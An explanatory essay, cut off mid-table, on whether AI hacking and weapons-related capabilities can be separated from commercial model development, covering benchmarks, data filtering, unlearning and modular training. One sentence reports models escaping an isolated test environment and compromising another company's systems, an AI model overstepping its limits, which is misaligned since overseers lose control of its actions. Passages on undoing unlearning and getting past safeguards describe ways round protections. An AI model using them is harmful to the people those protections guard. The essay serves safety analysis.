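# Can Dangerous AI Capabilities Be Separated from the Commercial Activity That Develops Them?

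## What is being asked, and four meanings of "inseparable"

A general-purpose AI model learns from broad data and can do many kinds of tasks, such as coding, research and office work. A few companies build the most capable ones and sell them to businesses and the public. Some of these models can also break into computer systems, help with weapons work, or take harmful actions that nobody asked for. People who build and study AI disagree about whether the products can exist without these dangers.

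A model sold to fix faulty code must find a security flaw before it can fix it, and anyone who knows where an unfixed flaw lies can also attack it. Anthropic, an American AI company, faced this with its model Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), written by Anthropic staff, says that the company did not explicitly train the model for its security skills. It attributes those skills to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and reports that the improvements that made the model better at patching flaws also made it better at exploiting them. Outsiders cannot inspect the training, so this rests on the company's word.

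Even so, the case is less settled than it looks, because repair plainly needs vulnerability discovery (finding a flaw), but it is much less clear that it needs exploit development (turning a known flaw into a working attack). Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding and fixing flaws but had a success rate near zero at building attacks by itself, according to Carlini and colleagues. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that exploit development was what most worried the company in the newer model. Anthropic's safety document for Mythos Preview, in the copy that hugobowne put online, likewise classes vulnerability detection as "dual use" and exploit development as "high risk dual use". So for a while there was a model that was useful for repair but lacked the most worrying capability. Could Anthropic have kept improving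 its models at repair without also making them better at building attacks?

That is one instance of the general question of whether anyone can separate dangerous capabilities from the commercial activity that develops them. People who answer "no" may mean any of four things, which are easier to understand if you know how a model is made.

### How companies make and sell a model

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI development as a series of stages. Developers first collect and clean an enormous body of text and other material. At this stage they can filter the data to remove dangerous material before the model learns from it.

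The next stage is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text from this collection. When it predicts wrongly, an algorithm slightly adjusts its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Pre-training runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Programmers don't write the resulting skills by hand, so a developer can't remove one by deleting a line of code.

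Later training shapes the model for use. Developers may reward answers that people prefer. They also use reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which rewards the model when a computer can verify that it succeeded, as with code that passes tests. Repairing software and attacking it are both checkable, since a computer can test whether the repair or the attack works. Developers can also try to remove particular knowledge from a trained model by altering it, which is called unlearning.

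A model is only one part of a product. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. Software can also let a model plan, use tools and pursue a goal over many steps, and developers call the result an agent. Products can also include safeguards. A safeguard classifier is a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks or redirects those that look dangerous. With verified access, a company gives vetted users abilities that it blocks for everyone else.

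Companies then release the product in one of two ways. Many keep the weights on their own servers and charge for use. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens, and that only selected organisations could buy it. Other developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Developers cannot recall these models afterwards, and users can remove their safeguards more easily.

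Distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", makes copying cheap. According to Bengio and colleagues, building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, yet some researchers have passed on strong abilities to an existing model with as few as 1,000 examples from a better one. A company that holds back a dangerous skill therefore has to worry about what others can learn from its model's answers, as well as about its own customers.

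### What counts as dangerous, and what counts as commercial

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause or greatly assist large-scale harm, whether a person directs the model or it acts unasked. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, written by Carter Musheno for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes that a skill becomes dangerous when it weakens a real constraint on a credible path to harm. A model that explains uranium enrichment brings a novice hardly any closer to a bomb, because the novice still has no centrifuges, but it may help a state that already has a nuclear industry. Attacks on software face few physical constraints, so the model's skill matters much more there.

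The words "acts unasked" cover what a model does on its own. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as the intentional use of AI for harmful ends, which excludes such actions. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also lists "autonomy risks" separately from misuse in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment during an internal evaluation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. No customer was involved, so vetting customers would not have helped.

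"Dual use" also has two meanings. In export control it usually means having both civilian and military uses. CFG's *Double-edged tech* takes this sense from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 countries. Other rules use the term for anything with both beneficial and harmful uses. This wider sense suits AI better, because the line between civilian and military doesn't separate a hospital's security team from a criminal gang.

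Commercial activity has three parts, and the danger could be tied to only one of them. The first is the products, such as the code-repair tools that Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have developed. The second is the incentives of revenue and competition, which are strong. The journalist Derek Thompson reports that Anthropic's annual recurring revenue rose from $9 billion to more than $20 billion between December 2025 and March 2026. The third is the research practices that the money pays for, such as heavy training on checkable tasks. If the danger comes from the research practices, withdrawing a repair tool from sale achieves little while the laboratory keeps training its models the same way.

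### Four kinds of separation

Each kind of separation can be tested with a yes-or-no question. Someone who calls the danger "inseparable" is answering "no" to at least one of these questions, and should say which.

| Kind | What would change | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Separation in training | What the model can do | Can a developer train a model that has the valued skill and lacks the dangerous one? |
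| Separation in design | What kind of system people buy | Can narrower or less autonomous systems meet the demand without ever needing the dangerous capability? |
| Separation in access | Who can use the capability, and for what | Can a company sell the capable model while withholding its dangerous uses from most users? |
| Separation in incentives | Who develops AI, or what they gain from it | Would such a change end the pursuit of the dangerous capability? |

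Separation in training is easy to confuse with separation in design. A developer who separates in training still sells a general-purpose model, but without one skill. Separation in design means considering whether the customer needs such a model at all. Many companies might be content with a tool that replaces outdated software components with versions that someone else has already fixed, which doesn't require discovering unknown flaws.

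Access differs from both because the dangerous capability still exists and the company only restricts who can use it. In practice, training and access can overlap. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method for producing two versions of a model from one training run, one with a dual-use capability and one without, so that a developer could give each version to different users.

The test for incentives is complicated when a dangerous skill arises as a by-product of general coding ability. In that case nobody is pursuing the skill, so a rule against pursuing it changes nothing. The incentive to build models that code better would have to change instead.

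Two invented cases show that a danger can be separable by one test and inseparable by another. In the first, a developer has tried everything to remove the attacking skill from a model that repairs code, and every attempt has ruined the repairs. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers and accepts code only from customers who prove that they own it. The danger is therefore inseparable in training but, as far as misuse goes, separable in access. In the second, the maker of a chemistry tutor can leave nerve agents out of the training data without pupils noticing a difference, so the danger is separable in training. It is inseparable in access, because the maker's whole business is publishing weights and it has no means of controlling what people do with them afterwards.

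Incentives can also prevent separation or, if they change, make it possible. Suppose hospitals want help with staff rotas and a narrow program would work perfectly well, but investors fund only companies that build general-purpose models. Separation is possible in design, but the incentives prevent it. Or suppose companies train models to win hacking contests only because a league table sells subscriptions. Perhaps nobody can teach that skill in a harmless form, but without the league table, companies would have no reason to teach it.

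So proving that one route fails doesn't prove that they all fail. Success on one route also doesn't protect against every danger, since the owner of the well-guarded repair model could still see it do something harmful during a test.

### Three measures of separation

The yes-or-no tests are a starting point, but few real methods work perfectly or fail completely. Three quantities describe how good a separation is: how much of the danger it removes, how much valued performance it sacrifices, and how long it withstands imitation and efforts to undo it.

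The measures of danger removed and performance lost are based on the work of Anderljung and Hazell, who argue that nearly every attempt to stop bad uses also hinders good ones. They call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. An intervention is well targeted when it cuts the harm from misuse by a large percentage and the value of legitimate use by a small one. They add that if the misuse could be catastrophic and the legitimate use is only convenient, even a poorly targeted restriction may be justified.

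*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), for example, describes a way of marking hazardous knowledge during training so that the model refuses to give it out. Across five models, the method kept 93% of an ordinary version's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while suppressing performance on a test of hazardous knowledge. But a general test can understate the loss, because any damage is likely to fall on subjects close to the dangerous one, and those make up a small part of the exam. Scores on those subjects, such as virology, would show the damage more clearly.

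How long a separation lasts is the measure people most easily forget. A separation can end because someone works around it, for example by finding a wording that gets past the safeguards or by retraining downloaded weights. It can also end because a rival offers the same capability without the restriction.

The following numbers are invented. A company has a model that repairs 80 of 100 test flaws and builds a working attack on 50 of them. The company is considering whether to retrain the model to remove the attacking skill or leave the model unchanged and put safeguards around it.

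| Invented figures | Original model | Retrained model | Guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws repaired, of 100 | 80 | 60 | 76 |
| Flaws attacked, of 100, one try each | 50 | 5 | 10 |
| Danger removed | | 90% | 80% |
| Valued performance lost | | 25% | 5% |
| What ends the separation | | One week's work by anyone who holds the weights | An equally skilled open-weight rival, after nine months |

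The retrained model removes 90% of the danger ((50 − 5) / 50), more than the guarded model does, but it also loses five times as many repairs. On these figures, most companies would choose the guarded model, and most customers would approve.

These figures assume one try per flaw, but attackers can try again. Suppose for simplicity that every flaw is equally hard and every try is independent. An attacker who makes 20 tries at a flaw succeeds against the guarded model with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, about 88%, and against the retrained model with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, about 64%. The attacker would succeed against the original model almost every time. By this measure, the guarded model removes only about 12% of the danger and the retrained model about 36%. The company can restore much of the lost protection by closing the accounts of people who keep trying, but only while the weights stay on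 its own servers.

As for duration, the week's work threatens the retrained model only if its weights get out. After nine months, the rival's open-weight model hurts both plans equally, because the attacker no longer needs this company's model.

### Why people disagree

Amodei makes an economic argument for inseparability. He argues that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, that others will build it nearly as fast if one company declines, and that the technology is "such a glittering prize" that any restraint is very hard to impose. His company sells the technology, which is a reason to read the argument with care but does not refute it. There is also a technical argument. According to *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), hazardous and benign tasks share vocabulary and reasoning pathways, so careless attempts to remove one degrade the other.

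On the other side, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in March 2026 that AI resembles industrialisation, a general change in what people can do, and that governments should regulate particular destructive uses. Someone who denies inseparability can also point to the gap between Claude Opus 4.6's ability to find flaws and its ability to exploit them, or to methods that suppress hazardous answers with modest drawbacks. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Amodei's argument is about incentives and Patel's is mostly about use. It is quite possible that companies will keep building the capability and that the law can still keep most people from doing harm with it.

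## Whether commercial training produces dangerous skills as a by-product

A company might build a dangerous capability without ever wanting it. According to the by-product argument, this is how AI models learn to hack:

1. Customers pay for models that write code, reason well and work for long stretches without supervision.
2. Training a model to do these things makes it more skilful in general.
3. A model can use the same general skill to attack software.
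4. So a company that trains only for what its customers want still ends up with a model that can attack software.

If the argument is sound, a company cannot avoid the danger by declining to teach its models to hack.

The first premise is mostly right. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the July 2026 announcement of a model for everyday use, about two dozen early customers praise the model for work such as debugging, financial models, contract edits and genomics. None of them mentions hacking. But Anthropic also sells the security skill directly through Claude Security, which scans a company's code for flaws and suggests patches. In September 2026 the product ran on Mythos 5.1, an earlier successor of Mythos Preview, according to that model's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with it. It now runs on Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic's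 *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also describes building Mythos 5 into other firms' security tools. So Anthropic now has a commercial reason to want models with this skill, even if it had none when the skill first appeared.

The third premise is also plausible, up to a point. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes a test, built with the browser maker Mozilla, that shows why. The model receives 50 groups of crashes from an old version of Firefox. It must find those that corrupt the browser's memory in a way it can exploit, pick one, and turn it into a program that copies a secret file. Much of this is debugging, which programmers do every day. Turning corrupted memory into control of the browser is a more specialised skill, and a model could conceivably be good at the rest without it.

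Most of the disagreement is about the second premise, and it began with Mythos Preview.

### Where Mythos Preview's skill came from

Carlini and colleagues say that general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy greatly changed what a model could do. McGuinness's *A Preview of Claude Mythos* quotes Anthropic's report that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. The oldest flaw had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years.

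Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) describes an earlier test in which Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 unknown flaws in open-source code. Anthropic gave it ordinary analysis tools and no special instructions. The result fits the company's account but doesn't prove much, because a model trained on security tasks wouldn't need instructions either.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, agrees with Anthropic. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute sees hacking ability increasingly emerging from general improvements in autonomy and programming. The institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview in these tests. Two rival companies could have reached the same point within a short time because the skill comes with general progress, or because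 both had started to train for it. The institute's tests can't settle which, because they measure what a finished model does and don't reveal what it was trained on.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who also trains models, proposed a different explanation in April 2026. He suspects that Anthropic had, for the first time, made hacking a serious part of the reinforcement learning that follows pre-training. Hacking suits this method very well because a computer can check the result and there is a huge supply of free software to practise on. Anthropic already had the isolated test machines that it used for coding tasks. Millidge points out that it could also have easily turned the hacking exercises it built for safety testing into training exercises. If it did, its safety work helped to produce the model's hacking ability.

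Millidge's evidence is the pattern of scores. Making a model larger usually improves it modestly at everything, whereas training it on one kind of task sharply improves it at that task. Mythos Preview improved enormously at hacking, a good deal at coding, and less at most other things. Millidge is an outsider and calls this inference "highly speculative".

If Anthropic is right, a model that never practises hacking should still get better at it as its coding improves. If Millidge is right, that model should be much worse at hacking than one that codes equally well but did practise. Millidge also expects imitators to catch up quickly, because they lack training exercises, which don't take enormous computing power to make. On this view, developers could probably bring existing open-weight models to a similar level within a year, by April 2027.

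### How large the jump was

The size of the jump depends on which skill is measured. In the CyberGym test, a model is given a description of a program's flaw and only has to make the program crash. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The gap is much wider when the model has to build a working attack. Cheng and colleagues tested both models on ExploitGym, a collection of 898 flaws in real software. With two hours for each flaw, Mythos Preview built working attacks on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15. They also used ExploitBench, which contains 41 old flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. Mythos Preview took full control of the engine through 21 of them, while no other model did so through any of them with the standard software.

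*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combines about fifteen such benchmarks into one index and fits a straight line to the scores of leading models since early 2025. Mythos Preview arrived in April with a score that the trend would have reached around November, which put it about seven months ahead (90% interval 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

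Most of those benchmarks measure exploit development, where Epoch AI concludes that the gain was clear. It is much less sure about vulnerability discovery, because the public tests of that skill had become too easy to separate the best models. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just offered selected defenders up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview under Project Glasswing, so more searching may explain some of the rise. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more advanced problems than earlier tools had.

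General ability jumped along with hacking ability, so the jump in hacking does not support Millidge's explanation. The Mythos models also lie above the earlier trend on Anthropic's own index of general ability, which combines many benchmarks. Adaptive Security's *Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Mythos Preview scored 97.6% in a mathematics competition for American school students, while Opus 4.6 scored 42.3%. Millidge's explanation could also account for the mathematics result, since computers can check mathematics too and companies had already trained their models heavily on it.

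Another detail in Epoch AI's analysis supports Millidge. Some testers had used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a copy saved before training had finished, which was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave to defenders in April was much better. If the two versions were the same size, as copies from one training run normally are, the improvement must have come from later training rather than from the model's size. That training could still have consisted entirely of ordinary coding tasks.

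### Models that Anthropic kept away from hacking

The closest thing to an experiment comes from models whose dangerous skills Anthropic deliberately tried to limit. The first was Opus 4.7, released the week after the company announced Project Glasswing. Anthropic reported that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. Opus 4.7 was better at programming than Opus 4.6 and worse at hacking than Mythos Preview. However, it was also less capable than Mythos Preview in general, so we would expect it to be worse at hacking even without those efforts.

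It is better to compare Opus 4.7 with its predecessor, and the efforts to restrain the newer model seem to have had a limited effect by that measure. Cheng and colleagues asked Anthropic's models to steal simulated money from smart contracts, which are programs that hold funds on a blockchain. Only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 could steal from a contract called truebit, so Opus 4.7 had overtaken its predecessor on that task at least.

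With Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, Anthropic took a simpler approach and, by its own account, intentionally avoided training them on cyber tasks. Opus 5 is almost equal in general ability to Mythos 5, which Anthropic also sells to the public with stronger safeguards under the name Fable 5. Opus 5 scored 162.1 on Anthropic's general index and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, a difference well within the margin of error. On CursorBench, a coding test, Opus 5 came within 0.5% of Fable 5's best score. On Frontier-Bench, another coding test, it beat every other model and more than doubled Opus 4.8's score.

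Their hacking scores were less even. Anthropic ran the following tests itself, with the safeguards switched off.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: share of targets where the model at least caused a memory crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147: complete exploits in 250 tries | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
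| CyScenarioBench: multi-stage attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

OSS-Fuzz is the most informative of these, because the model has to find the flaws without hints before it can exploit them. CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, tests whether a model can plan and carry out a whole attack on a simulated network.

The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is good evidence for the by-product argument. Anthropic says it trained neither model on cyber tasks, but Opus 5 built six times as many Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8 and scored 99 on ExploitBench, up from 2. Models can evidently learn a great deal about writing exploits without practising it directly.

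The comparison with Mythos 5 also gives Millidge's argument some support. Opus 5 was just as good at programming and nearly as good at finding flaws, but it built only 59% as many Firefox exploits and less than a third as many complete exploits in OSS-Fuzz. General ability therefore doesn't fully explain the difference. Something else gave Mythos 5 an advantage in building exploits, the step where the third premise looked weakest.

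Training on hacking could explain the gap, but Mythos 5 may also simply be a larger model. Opus 5 costs half as much to use as Fable 5, which suggests but doesn't prove that it is smaller. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*) thinks the lack of cyber training explains part of the gap, and notes that most everyday tasks don't need a model like Mythos. Stringing many exploits together may be one of the few tasks that do.

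Anthropic may also not have withheld the training completely. The company says that it did not "deliberately" train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, but the web pages it collected could have included security material, and some coding exercises could have involved security bugs. Part of the training data came from other models. If any of those had been trained in hacking, Opus 5 could have learned some of the skill from their output. That would make the rise from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 weaker evidence for the by-product argument than it appears.

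Finally, Anthropic has an interest in the result. It wanted to sell Opus 5 widely, and a gap in exploit development helps to justify that. The claim that hacking skill arises by itself also suits Anthropic, because its models have that skill. These interests don't make the scores wrong, but nearly all of the scores come from the company's own tests.

The one important outside test found a smaller gap. The AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated company networks and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. In one simulation, The Last Ones, it completed the entire attack in 8 of 10 attempts. The simulated networks contain outdated software, wrong settings and reused passwords, so skill at difficult exploits may matter less there than it does against Chrome or Firefox. Many real businesses have the same weaknesses, so the fact that Opus 5 was worse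 than Mythos 5 at breaking browsers offered them little reassurance. In July, Anthropic was selling to everyone, with safeguards, a model that the institute judged about as capable of this kind of attack as the one Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release in April.

If the whole gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 came from withholding cyber tasks, doing so removed 41% of the danger measured by Firefox exploits ((221 − 131) / 221), 69% measured by complete exploits in OSS-Fuzz, and 25% measured by ExploitBench. The loss in coding was close to zero, which makes this an unusually good trade-off. But the assumption is generous, and if size explains part of the gap, the true reductions are smaller.

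However, the separation did not last long. On 22 September 2026, two months after Opus 5, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which meets or exceeds Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new model. Three weeks earlier, Mythos 5.1 had been substantially ahead of Opus 5 on almost all such tests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the new model also matches Fable 5.1 on most ordinary work. One early tester used it to move 680,000 lines of code to a new system in less than a day.

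Anthropic's summary of the cyber tests leaves out whether it also withheld hacking tasks from Opus 5.5's training. If it did, general progress closed the gap in exploit development about fifteen weeks after the release of Mythos 5. That would greatly strengthen the by-product argument and mean that this kind of separation can only delay the danger. If it did not, the company stopped withholding the training after two models, which would be stronger evidence of its priorities than of what training can achieve. In either case, anyone relying on the Opus line's weaker exploit skills could do so for only one summer.

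The skill has reached cheaper models too. Claude Sonnet 5, from Anthropic's less expensive line, built no complete exploits on ExploitBench. *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sonnet 5.5, the next version, was the first Sonnet to need the larger models' cyber safeguards. Sonnet 5.5 also beat Anthropic's flagship on a coding test. Size is therefore a less convincing explanation for exploit skill than it was in July, although a model can inherit skills from a larger one through distillation.

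Fable 5.2, the newest of the public models, adds little evidence on this question. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2, the restricted counterpart of Fable 5.2, is highly capable at both cybersecurity and biology, but it does not say that it withheld anything from either model in training.

The held-back models support the by-product argument strongly for finding flaws and fairly well for exploiting them. Millidge may still be right about Mythos Preview. That would matter to anyone estimating how fast others can copy it, since a good set of exercises is easier to reproduce than a giant model. It would matter less to a company hoping to sell a model that programs very well but cannot hack, because Opus 5 reached most of Mythos 5's performance on several tests without the exercises.

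### Chemistry and biology

The by-product argument fits hacking especially well, because attackers and programmers do such similar work. It fits weapons less well. Designing medicines takes much of the same science as designing poisons, but few customers need to know how to make a nerve agent.

*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to examine the two kinds of knowledge separately. It tested 12 commercial models from four families (Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Kimi), released over a span of 41 months, on 3,773 multiple-choice questions in biology and chemistry. It classifies 3,469 of the questions as prerequisite science, the general knowledge someone would need before attempting anything dangerous, and the other 304 as specific to hazards.

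The models that did best on the whole set also tended to do best on the 304 hazardous questions, as we would expect if models learn hazardous knowledge along with general science. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.93, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. Eleven of the 12 models did worse on the hazardous questions, but the average drop was only 3.8 percentage points and the largest was 7.3. On those questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro took first place from GPT-5.5 by a margin too small to be meaningful. Knowledge also rose over time within every model family.

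This is what we would expect if the by-product argument were right, but the correlation is less impressive than it sounds. The 12 models range from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which answered 44% of the chemistry questions correctly, to GPT-5.5, which answered 79.5%. With a spread that wide, almost any two science tests would rank the models in a similar order. Of the 304 hazardous questions, 265 are about chemistry, so the study can show very little about biological weapons. The researchers also counted empty replies as wrong answers, so a model that refused to answer would score below its actual ability.

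Knowing the answer to a multiple-choice question is also far from being able to make a weapon, and the study's 12 models did no laboratory work. The Opus models are slightly more informative on this point. Opus 5 scored 10.2 percentage points higher than Opus 4.8 on Anthropic's organic chemistry benchmark and 7.7 points higher at predicting how changes to a protein affect its function. Drug companies would pay for both abilities. Opus 5 also made significant gains on Anthropic's automated tests for chemical and biological weapons risk, where it roughly matched Mythos 5. Anthropic still judged Mythos 5 the stronger model in this area, based on other evidence.

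Useful and hazardous scientific capabilities have increased together in the models that companies sell, but this does not show that they must. Programmers need to be able to debug, and anyone who can debug has learned much of what an attacker needs. Hazardous chemistry, by contrast, depends more on particular facts, such as which compounds to combine and under what conditions, and a developer can at least try to filter those facts out of the training data.

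## Whether dangerous knowledge can be kept out of a model

A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering the training data, by removing the knowledge after training (unlearning), or by confining it to a separate part of the network during training and deleting that part later. Researchers have tested all three methods, mostly on models far smaller than the ones companies sell.

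### Filtering the training data

To filter training data, a developer collects examples of text on the dangerous subject and uses them to build a classifier, a small program that scores other text by how much it resembles the examples. The developer runs the classifier over all the training data, discards any text that scores above a chosen cut-off, and trains a model from scratch on the rest. A lower cut-off removes more dangerous text but also more harmless text.

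Anthropic tried filtering material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models on equal amounts of data, one filtered and one unfiltered. Filtering lowered the score on WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge, from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing (2.9 of 8.7 percentage points). Scores on general knowledge, code, prose, and ordinary chemistry and biology did not fall significantly.

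That is a good tradeoff, but the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points better than guessing, so there was little knowledge to remove. The experiment also showed that good classifiers are hard to build. The classifier that did best on invented test documents took too much compute to run on all the data, and when the researchers added it as a second check on real data, the hazardous-knowledge score rose slightly.

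O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, ran a much larger public experiment. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) on 550 billion tokens each. The strict version of their filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list of words common in hazardous biology. This removed about 8% of the main collection. A milder version used a classifier to let some harmless documents back in during the last part of training. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

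The researchers found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so they dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also tested the models without showing the options together, and in that format the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering caused no noticeable loss on general tests outside biology. However, the researchers left virology out of their test of harmless biology because it overlapped too much with the hazardous questions, so the experiment doesn't measure what a vaccine company would lose by using a filtered model.

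The most impressive result is how well the filtered models resisted retraining, which people can attempt once they have downloaded a model. The models withstood about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues admit that this amount is small in absolute terms, and that anyone who can retrain a model a little can usually retrain it more. They think good data may be the bigger obstacle. WMDP and its accompanying texts cost more than $200,000 to make, even though they are fairly harmless stand-ins for truly dangerous material.

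Discarding whole documents wastes harmless text when only a sentence is dangerous, and it can miss dangerous passages in the documents that are kept. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from scraps of French inside English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. In one version, they left the unwanted tokens in the text but didn't train the model to predict them. In the other, they replaced the tokens with a blank marker.

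The researchers trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. These were too small to show any real weapons ability, so the researchers removed medical knowledge instead and tried to keep knowledge of biology. At the largest size, a model trained with medical tokens replaced by blanks needed 7,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model to predict medical text equally well. Filtering out whole documents raised the requirement only about 30 times. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It lost a little knowledge of biology and none that the researchers could measure in more distant subjects.

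Both kinds of filtering worked better in larger models, which is encouraging for their use on the largest. But when Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled some tokens, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A stricter cut-off can compensate for a poor classifier, but the model then learns everything else somewhat less well.

Some companies already filter dangerous material from their training data. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it filtered an open-weight model's training data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that AI companies are very secretive about this work, partly for competitive reasons and partly because of copyright. Outsiders can't judge how much the filtering achieved without knowing what a company removed and how it checked the result.

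### Why unlearned knowledge tends to return

Unlearning starts with a finished model, so it is much cheaper than training a new one. The developer trains the model a little more, aiming to make it do badly on a collection of hazardous text and as well as before on a collection of harmless text. Some methods push the model towards random predictions on the hazardous text. Others scramble its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, when it processes that text.

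But a model can satisfy both aims without losing the knowledge. It may have learned a subject over billions of small adjustments, and brief further training only has to keep that knowledge out of its answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes a similar problem with safety training, which often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. If the underlying weights have hardly changed, later training can remove the wrapper without teaching the subject again.

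Further training can undo unlearning by accident. O'Brien and colleagues took a model trained on unfiltered data and applied circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's processing of harmful examples. At first it worked about as well as filtering. But its effect wore off quickly when they trained the model further on ordinary encyclopaedia text, whereas the filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge. A business that adapts a downloaded model to its own documents could undo the unlearning without intending to.

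Filtered models can also learn a missing subject, but they have to start more or less from the beginning. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, restoring medical knowledge took 13 times as much text after the most effective filtering as after unlearning.

### GRAM: knowledge in removable parts

A commercial drawback of filtering is that it produces a single model with a fixed set of abilities. A vaccine laboratory may want to buy the same virology knowledge that the developer wants to keep from everyone else. The developer would have to train two models to serve both the laboratory and its other customers, and another model for each additional combination of subjects.

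*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to get all of these models from one training run. The company AE Studio developed the method, called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), with Anthropic. It builds on earlier work, including *Beyond Data Filtering*, which produced two versions of a model from one run.

A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer contains many neurons, simple units that combine the numbers they receive and pass on a result. GRAM adds some extra neurons to every layer and divides them into groups, one for each dangerous subject. Training then goes like this:

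1. When the model reads general text, training adjusts the general weights as usual. Now and then the software also switches on one of the extra groups, so that the general part works equally well with or without it.
2. When the model reads about a dangerous subject, such as virology, it uses both its general neurons and the virology group to predict the next word. Training then adjusts the virology group while the general weights stay frozen.
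3. After training, the developer deletes the virology group for most customers and keeps it for those who need it.

With four subjects, the output of each of these layers is a sum:

output = general(*h*) + *m*₁ · virology(*h*) + *m*₂ · cybersecurity(*h*) + *m*₃ · nuclear(*h*) + *m*₄ · code(*h*)

Here *h* is the input to the layer, and each *m* is 1 if the developer keeps the group and 0 if not. Four switches give 2⁴, or 16, possible configurations.

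In the second step of the main experiment, the researchers froze the general weights for only about half of the batches of dangerous text. Freezing them more often isolates the subject better, but it also makes the model worse at that subject when the group is switched on.

The researchers first took 2 million short children's stories on 48 topics, gave four topics (including alien encounters) their own groups, and trained a model with 26 million parameters. They scored it by its compute ratio against an ordinary model trained on everything. A ratio of 0.77 means that the model predicts a text as well as the ordinary model did 77% of the way through its training.

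| Compute ratio | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after some retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (a separate model for each combination) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM (one model) | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt, an unlearning method | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

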